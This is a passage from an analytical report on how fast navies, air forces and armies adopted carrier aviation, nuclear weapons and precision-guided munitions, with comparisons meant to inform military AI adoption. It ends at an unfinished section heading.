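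The Royal Navy lost most of its experienced fliers at once. Ambitious officers in the RAF got ahead by believing in strategic bombing. No Royal Navy officer commanded even a flight of the Fleet Air Arm until 1927. The RAF also opposed larger air groups on carriers, because every naval plane came out of the same limited supply. Even Britain's early lead became a disadvantage. Britain was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships," in van Tol's words, because it could not afford to replace its first carriers.

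Under British doctrine, aircraft found the enemy fleet and corrected the battleships' gunfire. When German planes attacked HMS *Ark Royal* early in the Second World War, the crew kept the ship's fighters below, out of the way of the antiaircraft guns. In November 1940 carrier biplanes put half the Italian battle fleet out of action at Taranto and lost two aircraft. Yet in a book on naval strategy published the next year, Admiral Sir Reginald Bacon acknowledged the raid and still described the airplane as an auxiliary.

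The Royal Navy eventually learned from the Americans how to fight with groups of carriers. It began to adopt their methods when HMS *Victorious* reached the Pacific in 1943, and needed about a year to get used to them. In January 1945, 112 of the 124 aircraft in a British raid on oil plants in Sumatra were American-built. Tritten estimates that the whole change in British doctrine took nearly 40 years.

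Japan, like the United States, left carrier aviation under its navy's control. In December 1922 it commissioned *Hosho*, the first purpose-built carrier to be completed. In April 1941 it grouped its main carriers under a single command, the First Air Fleet, two years before the Americans had a doctrine for doing so. Jones judges that Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots. But it trained new pilots too slowly to replace its losses at Midway and afterwards, so it could not keep fighting the way it had learned to.

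| Navy | First carrier with a full-length deck | Control of carrier aircraft between the wars | First massed carrier force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Hosho*, 1922 | Navy | First Air Fleet, 1941 | About 18 |
| United States | *Langley*, 1922 | Navy | Task Force 58, 1944 | About 22 |
| Britain | *Argus*, 1918 | RAF until 1937 | British Pacific Fleet, 1945 | About 27 |

Wright argues that doctrine must explain the three navies' different results, because all three had access to much the same technology and worked under treaty limits and tight budgets. The comparison does rule out lack of the invention as the reason Britain was late. But the doctrines also need explaining, and the most obvious difference behind them is who controlled the aircraft and the pilots' careers. All three countries could afford carriers, so organization mattered more here than money, the other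 part of Horowitz's adoption capacity.

Geography may also explain some of the gap. British planners expected to fight in places like the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based bombers, so they gave their carriers armored decks and enclosed hangars and accepted fewer aircraft. This was a reasonable choice, and in 1945 British carriers hit by kamikazes were back in action within hours. American and Japanese planners had to plan for a war across an ocean where, over large areas, only carriers could bring enough aircraft to the fight.

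### Peacetime preparation or Pearl Harbor?

In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that the Newport war games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory, and that the Navy had made most of the key decisions about its wartime fleet by 1933. Much evidence supports this. Designers of the *Essex* class, the large carriers at the center of the 1944 fleet, drew directly on work aboard the first three American carriers. Shipbuilders laid down *Essex* itself in April 1941, eight months before Pearl Harbor. Many of the officers who later commanded these ships learned to fly in the 1920s.

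But peacetime work had mostly taught the Navy to operate one carrier well. The treaties left it with too few carriers to practice operating several together, and van Tol found no record that anyone at Newport war-gamed multi-carrier operations in the 1930s. He finds this puzzling because by then Reeves commanded the entire US Fleet.

The omission hurt the Navy in 1942. It won at Midway in June despite poor coordination among its dive-bomber squadrons. In the fighting around Guadalcanal that autumn, its carriers operated alone or in loose pairs, with conflicting launch schedules and unreliable control of their fighters. The Japanese sank *Wasp* and *Hornet*. Osborne Hardison, who had commanded *Enterprise* at the Battle of Santa Cruz, wrote, "What is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

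The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the other common explanation, wrecked the American battleships and left carriers as the fleet's main offensive weapon. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* that this arguably forced the change. The attack probably saved years of argument over priorities, but it did not show the Navy how to use several carriers together, and PAC-10 was still eighteen months away.

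The Japanese and British cases also count against this explanation. Japan massed its carriers before it had lost any battleships. Britain had its own shock three days after Pearl Harbor, when Japanese land-based aircraft sank *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*. Yet it changed more slowly than the United States because it had fewer experienced aviators and worse aircraft.

On balance, navies developed most of their carrier doctrine through peacetime preparation. The large exception was doctrine for operating several carriers together, which came mainly from combat, some of it British. American observers aboard Royal Navy carriers from the winter of 1940–41 saw crews use radar to direct fighters against Italian aircraft, and Rear Admiral William Halsey tested the method on *Yorktown* the following summer.

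### How far the case applies to military AI

Wright thought the interwar years closely resembled 2002, with technology that aged quickly and too little money to buy everything. Daniels is more cautious about extending the comparison to AI. Like Ding and Dafoe, he stresses that AI can be used widely, whereas the carrier belonged to one service. He adds that an AI tool that works in one setting may fail in another. So no office can do for AI quite what Moffett's bureau did for naval aviation. Daniels noted in 2023 that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sat at the policy level, while the services would have to build and test most of the tools.

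Daniels also points out that private companies lead in AI. This differs from early naval aviation only in degree, since by van Tol's account the commercial aviation industry often adopted new technology before the Army and Navy did. The Bureau of Aeronautics also bought most of its planes from private firms such as Grumman and Douglas.

Daniels also recommends that planners experiment against a specific opponent, as the Navy did against Japan and as the Pentagon could against China. He credits the Navy with using real data on Japanese capabilities. But according to Van Tol, the players at Newport knew so little about Japanese carrier aviation that they usually gave the enemy the same aircraft as their own side. Japan was still a useful opponent because fighting it meant crossing an ocean and possibly losing bases.

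The time navies took to build their doctrine around carriers also includes a long wait for better engines and bombs. AI models have improved much faster than interwar aircraft did, so this wait should be shorter for AI-enabled defense. It is less clear that armed forces could save time on the last problem the Navy solved, which was getting many crews and commanders to work together under fire.

Finally, the carrier is an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. In the 1920s the Bureau of Aeronautics was also putting aircraft on submarines and giant airships, and an officer at the time could not have known which would matter. The Navy gave up on the airships after a series of crashes, including the loss of USS *Akron* in 1933, which killed Moffett.

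## How quickly did nuclear weapons change American doctrine?

The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. By the end of 1953 it had a bomber force trained to deliver such weapons at short notice, and a national policy that relied on them. Eight years is very fast compared with the 34 that carrier warfare took. But American and allied leaders took another 14 years to agree on a less drastic way to use the weapons.

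The first of the four milestones, a working demonstration, came in the summer of 1945. The Army Air Forces had reached the second in December 1944, before a bomb existed, when they formed the 509th Composite Group, the unit that later bombed Hiroshima. In March 1946, General Carl Spaatz set up Strategic Air Command (SAC) to run the long-range bombers.

Official doctrine took longer. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved Halfmoon, a war plan that relied on atomic attacks against the Soviet Union, but it did not give units general guidance on how to fight. The Air Force published a manual on its basic doctrine in 1953 and one on strategic air operations in 1954.

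The last milestone is hard to date because no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Readiness for nuclear war is the best substitute, and the Air Force Historical Support Division's *The Emergence of the Strategic Air Command* describes SAC in 1953 as a combat force able to retaliate immediately. Krepinevich's figure of roughly fifteen years is longer, probably because it includes ballistic missiles.

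### Strategic Air Command before and after LeMay

For its first two and a half years, Strategic Air Command (SAC) could not have carried out its mission. Meilinger (2012), in *Bomber*, puts the American stockpile at 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. When SAC ordered 180 bombers to stage a mock attack on New York in May 1947, only 101 arrived. In January 1948 it had six trained atomic crews. A team of 39 people took two days to assemble one bomb, and when the Berlin crisis began that March, the only such team was in the Pacific preparing for a test.

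Secrecy caused some of this. In April 1947 General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of the air arm's research, asked how many bombs the country had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers. War planners also had to guess, and in January 1946 they drew up an attack that needed 196 bombs when the country had nine at most.

Bad management also weakened Strategic Air Command. Its first commander, George Kenney, was often away, and his deputy wanted every pilot to learn navigation, bombing, radar and engineering as well. Crews spent so much time on each other's jobs that they got worse at their own. To protect their scores, they practiced from 15,000 feet, far below combat altitude, and aimed their radar at special reflectors on the Gulf Coast.

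The Berlin crisis exposed this. Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked whether SAC was ready, was told that it was according to the reports, and retorted that he did not care about the reports. The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to fly with the crews for ten weeks. Lindbergh found the average SAC pilot less skilled than the average airline pilot. In September 1948 Vandenberg fired Kenney and gave the command to LeMay.

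LeMay began by ordering every available bomber to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, from high altitude, at night and by radar. He later said that not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed. SAC's own history gives a slightly less severe account, but it records an average miss of two miles. Air Force planners expected an atomic bomb to devastate about four square miles, a circle with a radius of just over a mile, so a bomb that missed by two miles would have left its target outside the devastated area.

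After that, SAC practiced constantly. Its radar bombing runs rose from 888 in 1946 to 43,722 in 1950. Crews studied thousands of radar pictures of Baltimore, which LeMay considered the American city most like a European one. Inspectors landed at bases unannounced and told the commander to carry out the war plan. In June 1949 LeMay opened a school for the best crews, and half the first class failed to graduate. After eight classes, bombing scores had improved by more than 50 percent.

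LeMay also got permission to promote members of outstanding crews on the spot, and promoted 237 officers in the first year. If a crew failed a check flight, all its members lost the extra rank. Rosen's promotion path usually takes a generation to produce senior officers, but LeMay could reward the new skills within months because he was improving a specialty that already dominated the service.

LeMay had a lot of help building up Strategic Air Command (SAC). Vandenberg gave the atomic strike units priority for Air Force resources in October 1949, the nuclear stockpile grew, and the Korean War brought larger budgets. By the time LeMay left in 1957, SAC had nearly 224,000 airmen.

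### Why the Air Force hurried and the admirals revolted

American airmen had wanted to win wars by bombing an enemy's industry since 1917, when Colonel Edgar Gorrell proposed it for Germany. Doing so in the Second World War took thousands of bombers. The atomic bomb promised the same result with far fewer, and the early models weighed 10,000 pounds, so only a modified B-29 could carry one. Adopting the bomb didn't require pilots to give up flying or any powerful branch of the service to shrink. Posen's finding that services left alone refine what they already do usually implies slow change, but it helps explain why doctrine changed quickly in this case, since the bomb suited a strategy airmen already favored.

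The bomb also helped airmen get funding. They won independence from the Army in 1947, and strategic bombing was the best argument for a separate service. By the end of the 1950s, the Air Force received nearly half of all defense spending, and about a third of that share went to Strategic Air Command (SAC). But enthusiasm alone did not make the service ready. In January 1948, before the Berlin blockade, one Air Force general called its atomic program "infirm."

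The same weapon was a threat to the Navy. In March 1948 Forrestal met the service chiefs at Key West, Florida, and made strategic air warfare a primary function of the Air Force. The Navy still went ahead with plans for a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier, the *United States*, that could launch bombers large enough to carry atomic weapons. Vandenberg put the cost at $1.265 billion, including its aircraft and escorts, or 8 percent of the annual defense budget. Shipbuilders laid the keel on April 18, 1949. Five days later a new defense secretary, Louis Johnson, canceled the ship without consulting the Navy secretary, who resigned.

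The fight that followed is known as the Revolt of the Admirals. Cedric Worth, an aide to a senior Navy official, secretly circulated an unsigned paper alleging corruption in the purchase of the Air Force's new bomber, the B-36. In August he admitted to a congressional committee that he had written it and had no proof. Naval officers testified in October that the B-36 could not get through Soviet defenses and that an atomic campaign was immoral and unwise. Admiral Arthur Radford called it "morally reprehensible," according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The chief of naval operations, Louis Denfeld, backed the officers, and President Truman removed him.

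Meilinger, a retired Air Force colonel, treats the moral argument as a pretext, since the Navy was eager to take part in the bombing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals* maintains that Navy leaders neither denied the Air Force its strategic role nor sought that role for themselves. The second claim is hard to accept in full, because in 1948 Admiral Daniel Gallery had written that the Navy was "destined to deliver the Atom Bomb" and should campaign to prove it could do so better than the Air Force.

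The admirals nevertheless had good reason to question the plan. In May 1949 a board of the Joint Chiefs' own experts, led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, reported on what the atomic offensive would achieve against the cities SAC was training to hit. The board assumed that the bombers would get through and that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of their targets. Even then, it said only that the attack "would probably affect the war effort" and the Soviet will to fight.

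After the Korean War began in June 1950, defense budgets tripled. There was then money for both bombers and carriers, so nobody settled the argument over which to fund on its merits.

### Polaris: a special office and five years

By 1955 the new naval chief was Admiral Arleigh Burke, who in 1949 had run the office that helped prepare the Navy's case against the Air Force. The Air Force was developing ballistic missiles, and the Navy wanted its own. That September the Defense Department paired the Navy with the Army to develop the Jupiter missile. Two Navy bureaus, Aeronautics and Ordnance, then fought over which would lead the Navy's part of the work, in what FAS calls a "tug of war."

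On November 17, 1955, the Navy secretary created a separate Special Projects Office. Rear Admiral William Raborn took charge in December. He was acceptable to both sides because he was an aviator who had also served in the Bureau of Ordnance. Time reported that he started with $37 million, a staff of 45 and a target date of 1963. The Jupiter missile was bulky and ran on liquid fuel, so it was poorly suited to submarines. The Navy abandoned it for Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile that a submerged submarine could fire more than a thousand miles.

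Raborn saw his job as getting money and keeping other people away from his managers. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) describes how the program's supporters controlled a threatening political environment by presenting the missile's role as unique and crucial to the nation, and by bringing potential critics into the program.

Some critics were in the Navy, where officers feared that Polaris would take money from other programs. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, Burke apparently had assurances of funding from outside the Navy's general budget, but these were not fully met. In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Pentagon gave Polaris emergency priority for funds. Raborn's office also had first claim on money and staff within the Navy.

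The Navy moved its target date forward to 1960. To save time, builders cut apart an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for sixteen missiles. The submarine became USS *George Washington*, which left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960, five years after the office was created.

Rivalry gave the Navy a reason to hurry, and emergency funding let Raborn start without waiting for the normal budget process. His independence mattered because a missile submarine combines a hull, a reactor, a guidance system and a warhead, which were ordinarily the responsibility of different organizations. His office could accept slightly less range in exchange for a smaller missile without having to negotiate an agreement between bureaus.

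Polaris also required very little of the rest of the fleet. The submarine's job was to hide, listen for orders and fire if told to. Its crew needed new skills, but surface captains and carrier pilots could go on working as before. Five years is therefore a good guide to how fast a determined service can field a self-contained weapon, but a much weaker guide to how fast a service can change when thousands of units have to work together differently.

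### The Pentomic division

That harder task fell to the Army. The Eisenhower administration was putting its money into air power, and ground troops seemed to have little place in a war that bombers would decide. Under its chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, the Army responded by designing a division for the nuclear battlefield. The name "Pentomic" combined "pent-," for the division's five main units, with "atomic."

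An American infantry division of the early 1950s had about 17,000 soldiers in three regiments, each with three battalions. If a regiment massed for an attack, one atomic shell could wipe it out. The Pentomic division replaced the regiments and infantry battalions with five battle groups, and had fewer than 14,000 soldiers. According to Military Wiki, a colonel commanded each group, which had four rifle companies, a mortar battery and a headquarters company. The groups would spread out so that one bomb could destroy at most one of them, and each could fight alone for a time. After the division's own atomic weapons had opened a gap in the enemy line, the groups would come together, attack through it and disperse again.

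The Army reorganized quickly. The 101st Airborne Division converted to the Pentomic structure first, in 1956, and most other divisions followed within about two years. But RAND's *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century* dates the whole Pentomic era to 1956–1960. In 1961 the Army decided to bring back battalions, this time grouped under brigades, in what it called the ROAD division.

Many of the failures were practical. Without battalion headquarters, a colonel had to control every company directly, across more ground than before and with radios that often could not cover the distance. Troops needed armored carriers to scatter and regroup, but the division had only enough to move one battle group at a time. Lieutenant colonels no longer had battalions to command, so officers could go from leading a company to leading a battle group with no command in between. The Davy Crockett, a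 launcher that let a few infantrymen fire a tiny atomic warhead up to about two and a half miles, reached units in 1961, when the Army was already planning the division's replacement.

The division was also poorly suited to a war without atomic weapons. The Army had just fought such a war in Korea and might have to fight another, but the new division had given up soldiers and conventional artillery that it would need.

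In 1956 the US Army adopted a smaller division, whose size was doubtful even for nuclear war. In July 1953 General Matthew Ridgway, then NATO's commander in Europe, had reported that using nuclear weapons would require more troops, because so many would be killed or wounded. Pedlow notes in *NATO Strategy documents 1949-1969* that the finding was controversial. It was also inconvenient for governments that hoped nuclear weapons would save money.

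SAC started out in worse shape than the Army, but it could find its mistakes in peacetime because a bombing crew could learn each night how many feet it had missed by. The Army had no such way to rehearse a battle in which both sides used atomic weapons, so it could not tell whether a division's five battle groups would survive, or whether frightened and irradiated soldiers would regroup on command. It had changed its organization and manuals before it had the radios, vehicles or evidence to support the changes.

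### Massive retaliation and the slow way back

In February 1952 NATO's members agreed to raise 96 divisions by 1954, but they soon found that they could not afford them. The Eisenhower administration chose a cheaper course. NSC 162/2, its policy paper of October 1953, said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as any other weapons. The threat to answer aggression with a huge nuclear attack became known as massive retaliation. NATO adopted much the same approach fourteen months later, in a December 1954 document called MC 48. The alliance could move that quickly because the bombers already existed and its members did not want to pay for the dozens of divisions they would otherwise have needed.

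A usable plan took until 1960, when a joint staff under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the services' nuclear strikes. According to the National Security Archive, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, together twelve times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also reports estimated deaths of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

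Fifteen years after Hiroshima, the United States had a large and well-drilled nuclear force, but the plan for using it alarmed leaders in two administrations. Top commanders called the plan a hazard to their own side as well as to the enemy. Eisenhower reportedly said that it frightened the devil out of him, and his successor's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was also appalled. Yet the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) finds that the first version revised under McNamara was still massively destructive.

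Massive retaliation may have achieved its purpose of preventing a war, since the Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, but nobody can show what Soviet leaders would have done without it. The threat was much less convincing in a smaller crisis. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the Western allies give up their position in West Berlin. General nuclear war would have been out of all proportion to a blocked road, and by then Soviet bombers could reach American cities, with missiles soon to follow. From 1959 American, British and French planners worked out a graduated series of smaller responses for Berlin. Pedlow concludes that flexible response, the idea of matching force to the attack and escalating by steps, was already a reality there by 1962.

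NATO as a whole took far longer. President Kennedy's administration made stronger conventional forces its priority for Europe in April 1961, and McNamara repeatedly argued for them at alliance meetings. The French government feared that any sign of hesitation would weaken the nuclear guarantee. President Charles de Gaulle already doubted that an American president would sacrifice Chicago for Lyon. Other members also had doubts, and a 1963 draft that called for more flexibility stalled. Work resumed only after France left NATO's military command in 1966. The allies adopted flexible response in December 1967 and two years later approved the measures to carry it out.

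Much of the delay was political, since France could block a change that the other members might have accepted. Cost also contributed, because flexible response required governments to pay for some of the divisions that massive retaliation had let them avoid. But once adopted, flexible response lasted until 1991, far longer than any of NATO's earlier strategies.

The United States therefore acquired a nuclear posture in about eight years, but NATO took 22 to reach a doctrine it was willing to keep. With AI, acquiring a posture quickly would again be the easier part. A defense ministry with enough money and a service that wants the mission could probably field large numbers of autonomous weapons within a decade, but its leaders would still have to work out when to use them.

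## Why did precision strike take decades?

Precision strike means finding targets at a distance and hitting them with guided weapons. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and the bombs worked well from the start. Yet more than 90 percent of the munitions in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq were unguided, and guided ones became the majority only in Afghanistan in 2001. Engineers needed some of those 33 years to build sensors, satellites and cheap guidance kits. For much of the remaining time, the Air Force had a better bomb but saw little need for it.

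### The bomb was ready in 1968

Guided weapons go back to the Second World War, when German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided bombs in 1943 (Watts, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, 2007). Laser guidance came later but developed quickly. The first laser worked in a laboratory in 1960, and by 1965 Army engineers in Alabama had a pulsed laser and a detector that could find the laser's spot. The Air Force then paid two companies to build rival guidance kits for ordinary bombs. Texas Instruments won with the cheaper design, partly because it could afford twice as many test drops and improved its accuracy along the way.

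To use the bomb, the crew of one F-4 fighter circled the target and held a laser beam on it. A second F-4 dived and released the bomb into the cone of reflected light, and a sensor in the bomb's nose steered it toward the bright spot. In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968, more than half of the 76 bombs dropped scored direct hits. Pilots who dropped unguided bombs on heavily defended targets in North Vietnam had put only half of them within 500 feet of the target.

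The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried most of the supplies moving south from the capital. Between 1965 and 1968 the Air Force and Navy flew some 870 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft without bringing down a span. On May 13, 1972, fourteen F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. No train crossed for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon had trucks moving again.

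The same campaign exposed the bomb's limits. Clouds had kept crews from using it at Thanh Hoa two weeks earlier. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force's part of the campaign, had only six of the pods that let a crew aim the laser while dodging missiles, and he lost two in July. He reorganized his daylight raids around protecting the rest. American airmen in Southeast Asia had built a new way of fighting around a weapon that probably made up no more than a third of one percent of the tonnage they dropped in the war.

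### Why the Air Force didn't follow up

By 1975 Vogt commanded the US air forces in Europe, and he told an interviewer, "Lasers simply aren't the answer in that kind of environment." European skies were often cloudy, and crews could not yet aim the laser well at night. Soviet antiaircraft missiles also forced NATO pilots to plan on flying too low for the early bombs to detect the laser spot.

These were real technical problems, and engineers slowly solved some of them. Infrared pods that worked at night reached a few units in the early 1980s. A new version of the bomb for low-altitude release was so expensive and troublesome that the Air Force secretary ended the program in 1985, when less than a tenth of the planned kits were in stock.

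Confidence in the airplane also slowed the adoption of guided weapons. The F-16 had a computer that showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and bombs dropped this way on practice ranges were very accurate. Many officers concluded that unguided bombs dropped from such a jet would do nearly as well as guided weapons for less money. But the accuracy depended on releasing the bomb from low altitude. Watts calculated that an aiming error that causes a 25-foot miss from 3,500 feet causes a miss of more than 127 feet from 18,000 feet. F-16 pilots over Iraq in 1991 often released their bombs from about that height to stay above anti-aircraft guns.

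Pilots had personal reasons to resist too. In the fighter squadrons of the 1960s and 1970s, the pilots who bombed most accurately on the range had the highest standing, and guided bombs made their skill less valuable. Watts, who flew F-4s in Vietnam, thinks the fighter community's beliefs explain the delay better than immature technology does, though he says no explanation fully satisfies him.

The history of bad-weather guidance supports him. A bomb that steers by its own motion sensors works through cloud because it doesn't need a clear view of the target. Northrop and Boeing began working on such kits in the early 1980s, and one passed a drop test from 20,000 feet in 1989. Neither the Air Force nor the Navy turned the idea into a weapon until after the Gulf War. The complaint about European weather was sound in 1975, but by the late 1980s the services had a promising solution they weren't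 using.

### Assault Breaker and the Soviet theorists

A moving tank column is harder to strike than a bridge because it has to be found again every few minutes. In 1975 a Pentagon study, with a summary drafted by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, looked for conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones. Three years later William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, started Assault Breaker, a program to try the idea against Soviet armor. An airborne radar would detect vehicles moving up behind the front, a computerized command post would assign the targets, and a missile would release small guided weapons above them.

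Tests at White Sands, New Mexico, had shown by the early 1980s that precision strike was technically feasible. A defense magazine reported in 1982 that several rockets might destroy a company of 13 armored vehicles, much as a small nuclear weapon would. But no service controlled the whole system, and its parts went forward as separate programs. The radar plane, JSTARS, and the Army's long-range missile, ATACMS, first saw combat in 1991. The small guided weapons took longer. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that carries a descendant of them, among the weapons it first used in combat that year, about two decades after the tests.

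Soviet officers took the tests more seriously than the US Air Force did. They had been discussing a new military revolution since the mid-1970s, and they called the combination of sensors, computers and guided missiles a "reconnaissance-strike complex." According to Andrew Marshall, the longtime head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, they ran exercises that assumed NATO had one. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such weapons would make conventional forces at least ten times more destructive, with effects close to those of nuclear weapons.

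The Soviet Union never built an equivalent network. It lagged in the microelectronics and computers that every part depended on, and Ogarkov lost his post a few months after making the prediction. Good theory did not make up for a weak civilian electronics industry, which is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's argument about general-purpose technologies. Even rich countries found the network hard to copy. Watts writes that only the United States had paid for worldwide satellite navigation of the necessary quality, and that armored divisions had been far easier for other states to copy before and during the Second World War.

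### How the Army changed its manual in six years

While the Air Force hesitated over the bomb, the Army rewrote its doctrine twice. General DePuy and a small group of officers who had studied the 1973 Arab-Israeli war wrote its 1976 field manual, *Operations*. They expected a Soviet attack on West Germany and told commanders to shift battalions sideways to mass fire in front of the main thrust. Critics inside and outside the Army objected that this doctrine, known as Active Defense, was too passive and left too few troops in reserve. It also barely addressed the second wave of Soviet divisions.

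General Donn Starry had helped write the 1976 manual, but when he commanded a corps in Germany he saw how serious the second wave would be. In 1977 he took over Training and Doctrine Command, the Army headquarters responsible for the manual. Officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, including Huba Wass de Czege and Don Holder, drafted a replacement, and the Army published it in August 1982 as AirLand Battle. Commanders were now supposed to seize the initiative and attack the enemy's rear while fighting his leading units. A corps commander had to plan for enemy formations up to three days from the front.

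The change took only six years because it needed few people and little money. One headquarters controlled the text, its commander, Starry, wanted the change, and none of the branches, including armor, infantry and artillery, risked being eliminated. Starry was also able to have officers debate drafts in the schools he ran, so many knew the ideas before the manual came out.

The Army adopted its AirLand Battle doctrine in 1982, but the equipment took longer to arrive. The Multiple Launch Rocket System, a new weapon for attacking beyond the front, reached initial operational capability in 1983, and its first full battalion did not reach Europe until 1986. JSTARS and ATACMS, the systems best suited to finding and hitting the enemy's second wave, were still in development. Until they arrived, the Air Force would have to carry out much of the deep attack, and it had not adopted AirLand Battle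 as its own doctrine. The two services signed an agreement on 31 joint projects in 1984.

By the Army primer's distinction, the deep-attack part of AirLand Battle was a concept in 1982 and became doctrine only later. Publishing it early still gave weapons designers a goal and schools something to teach, and brigades could rehearse against a trained opposing force at the new National Training Center in California. By the Gulf War, officers had nine years of practice. The Pentomic division had also started from a manual ahead of its equipment, but in the 1980s the Army tested its ideas more, without changing its formations as much.

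### From 8 percent to two-thirds

Vogt had six good laser pods in Vietnam, but by 1991 General Chuck Horner had more than a hundred aircraft, mostly F-111Fs and stealthy F-117s, that could find targets at night and guide bombs onto them. A few planners, including David Deptula and John Warden, built the air campaign around these aircraft. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal*, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion credited guided weapons with nearly 75 percent of the targets hit, although they were about a tenth of the munitions used.

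Most other counts for 1991 are lower. In *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, Watts (2011) puts the guided share at about 8 percent of more than 230,000 munitions. *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, a study by the Norwegian defense institute FFI, gives 7 to 8 percent. StrategyPage gives 5 percent in *Air Weapons* (2002) and 7 percent in a 2003 item. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's weapons chief, as saying 2 percent.

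Both StrategyPage items put the guided share of munitions used in Kosovo in 1999 at about 35 percent. The Monitor reported 98 percent for American munitions, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure unless the 98 percent covers only part of the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve ‘Smart’ Bombs* suggests that at least the early strikes were almost entirely guided. The 35 percent is the least reliable figure in the series because it comes from a military news website rather than an official count.

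The later figures for the guided share of munitions agree better. StrategyPage gives 56 percent for Afghanistan in one item and about 50 percent in the other. The U.S. Air Force's official history page *2003* gives 68 percent for the first six weeks in Iraq and describes this as similar to Afghanistan. The Air Force's detailed count for Iraq, 19,948 guided munitions and 9,251 unguided, also comes to 68 percent. Watts gives about 65 percent of a slightly smaller total.

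| Campaign | Most usable guided share | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 8% (Watts) | 2% to about 10% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 35% (StrategyPage) | 98% of American munitions (The Christian Science Monitor) |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 50–56% (StrategyPage) | Near 68% (U.S. Air Force) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% (U.S. Air Force) | About 65% (Watts) |

American forces used about 17,000 guided weapons in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq and not many more in the 2003 war. Their use of unguided munitions fell from more than 210,000 to about 9,000. The guided share therefore rose mainly because air forces gave up mass bombing.

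The share of weapons used that are guided also depends on the size of the war. Kaminski said that guided weapons made up over 90 percent of what US forces used in Bosnia in 1995. The share was much lower in Kosovo four years later. Bosnia was a far smaller campaign, and a small stock of guided bombs can cover nearly every target in a short campaign.

Still, the share was half or more in every count for Afghanistan. American air forces reached the report's fourth milestone, when most of the relevant force fights the new way, about 33 years after the first combat trial but only ten years after the Gulf War. The shorter span may be a better guide for AI, because armed forces already have the satellites, data links and guided weapons that airmen lacked in 1968. But those ten years began after a victory had persuaded the Air Force's leaders, and no comparable event has yet settled the argument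 over autonomous weapons.

### Cheap kits, full warehouses and trained staffs

The share rose fastest after 1999, when a cheap guided bomb that worked in any weather became widely available. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It uses motion sensors and GPS signals to steer to coordinates the crew enters before release. The Pentagon had begun consolidating its satellite navigation projects in 1973 and launched the first pre-operational GPS satellite in 1978, so this part of the delay was largely technical.

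Price mattered as much as accuracy. Through 2005 a JDAM kit cost about $21,000 on average, while a Tomahawk cruise missile cost nearly $2 million. Program managers had set a firm price ceiling at the start and let contractors use commercial parts. In 1999 only the B-2 bomber could drop the weapon, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*, nearly all combat aircraft in the fleet were certified to carry it by 2001.

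The supply of guidance kits then became the limit. The United States had about 11,500 kits in October 2001, and the inventory shrank by 1,400 to 1,500 a month during the first two months of the war in Afghanistan. The Pentagon paid for a second production line to raise output to 2,800 a month by August 2003. A force that relies on guided weapons has to replace them as fast as it fires them, as Ukraine later found with its cheap drones.

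The people and procedures needed to use precision weapons lagged behind the weapons themselves. In the first months in Afghanistan, about half the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defense targets missed. Watts blames a poor targeting pod and how little crews had practiced. When the Iraq war began in 2003, the headquarters running the air campaign grew from 672 people to 1,966, and only about 43 percent of them had formal training for the work.

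*Military Operations* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that Central Command had received mission reports from Afghanistan in at least 23 formats, which staff had to reconcile by hand. Damage assessment, which means checking whether a strike worked, had no career specialty. Analysts learned it during the war and could not keep up, which could delay ground troops waiting to hear whether the way ahead was clear. GAO also blamed officers' loyalty to their own services for undermining earlier attempts at common standards. More accurate bombs could not fix these problems, and AI that speeds up target selection, as in Iran in 2026, could make the damage-assessment backlog worse.

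### Was it a revolution?

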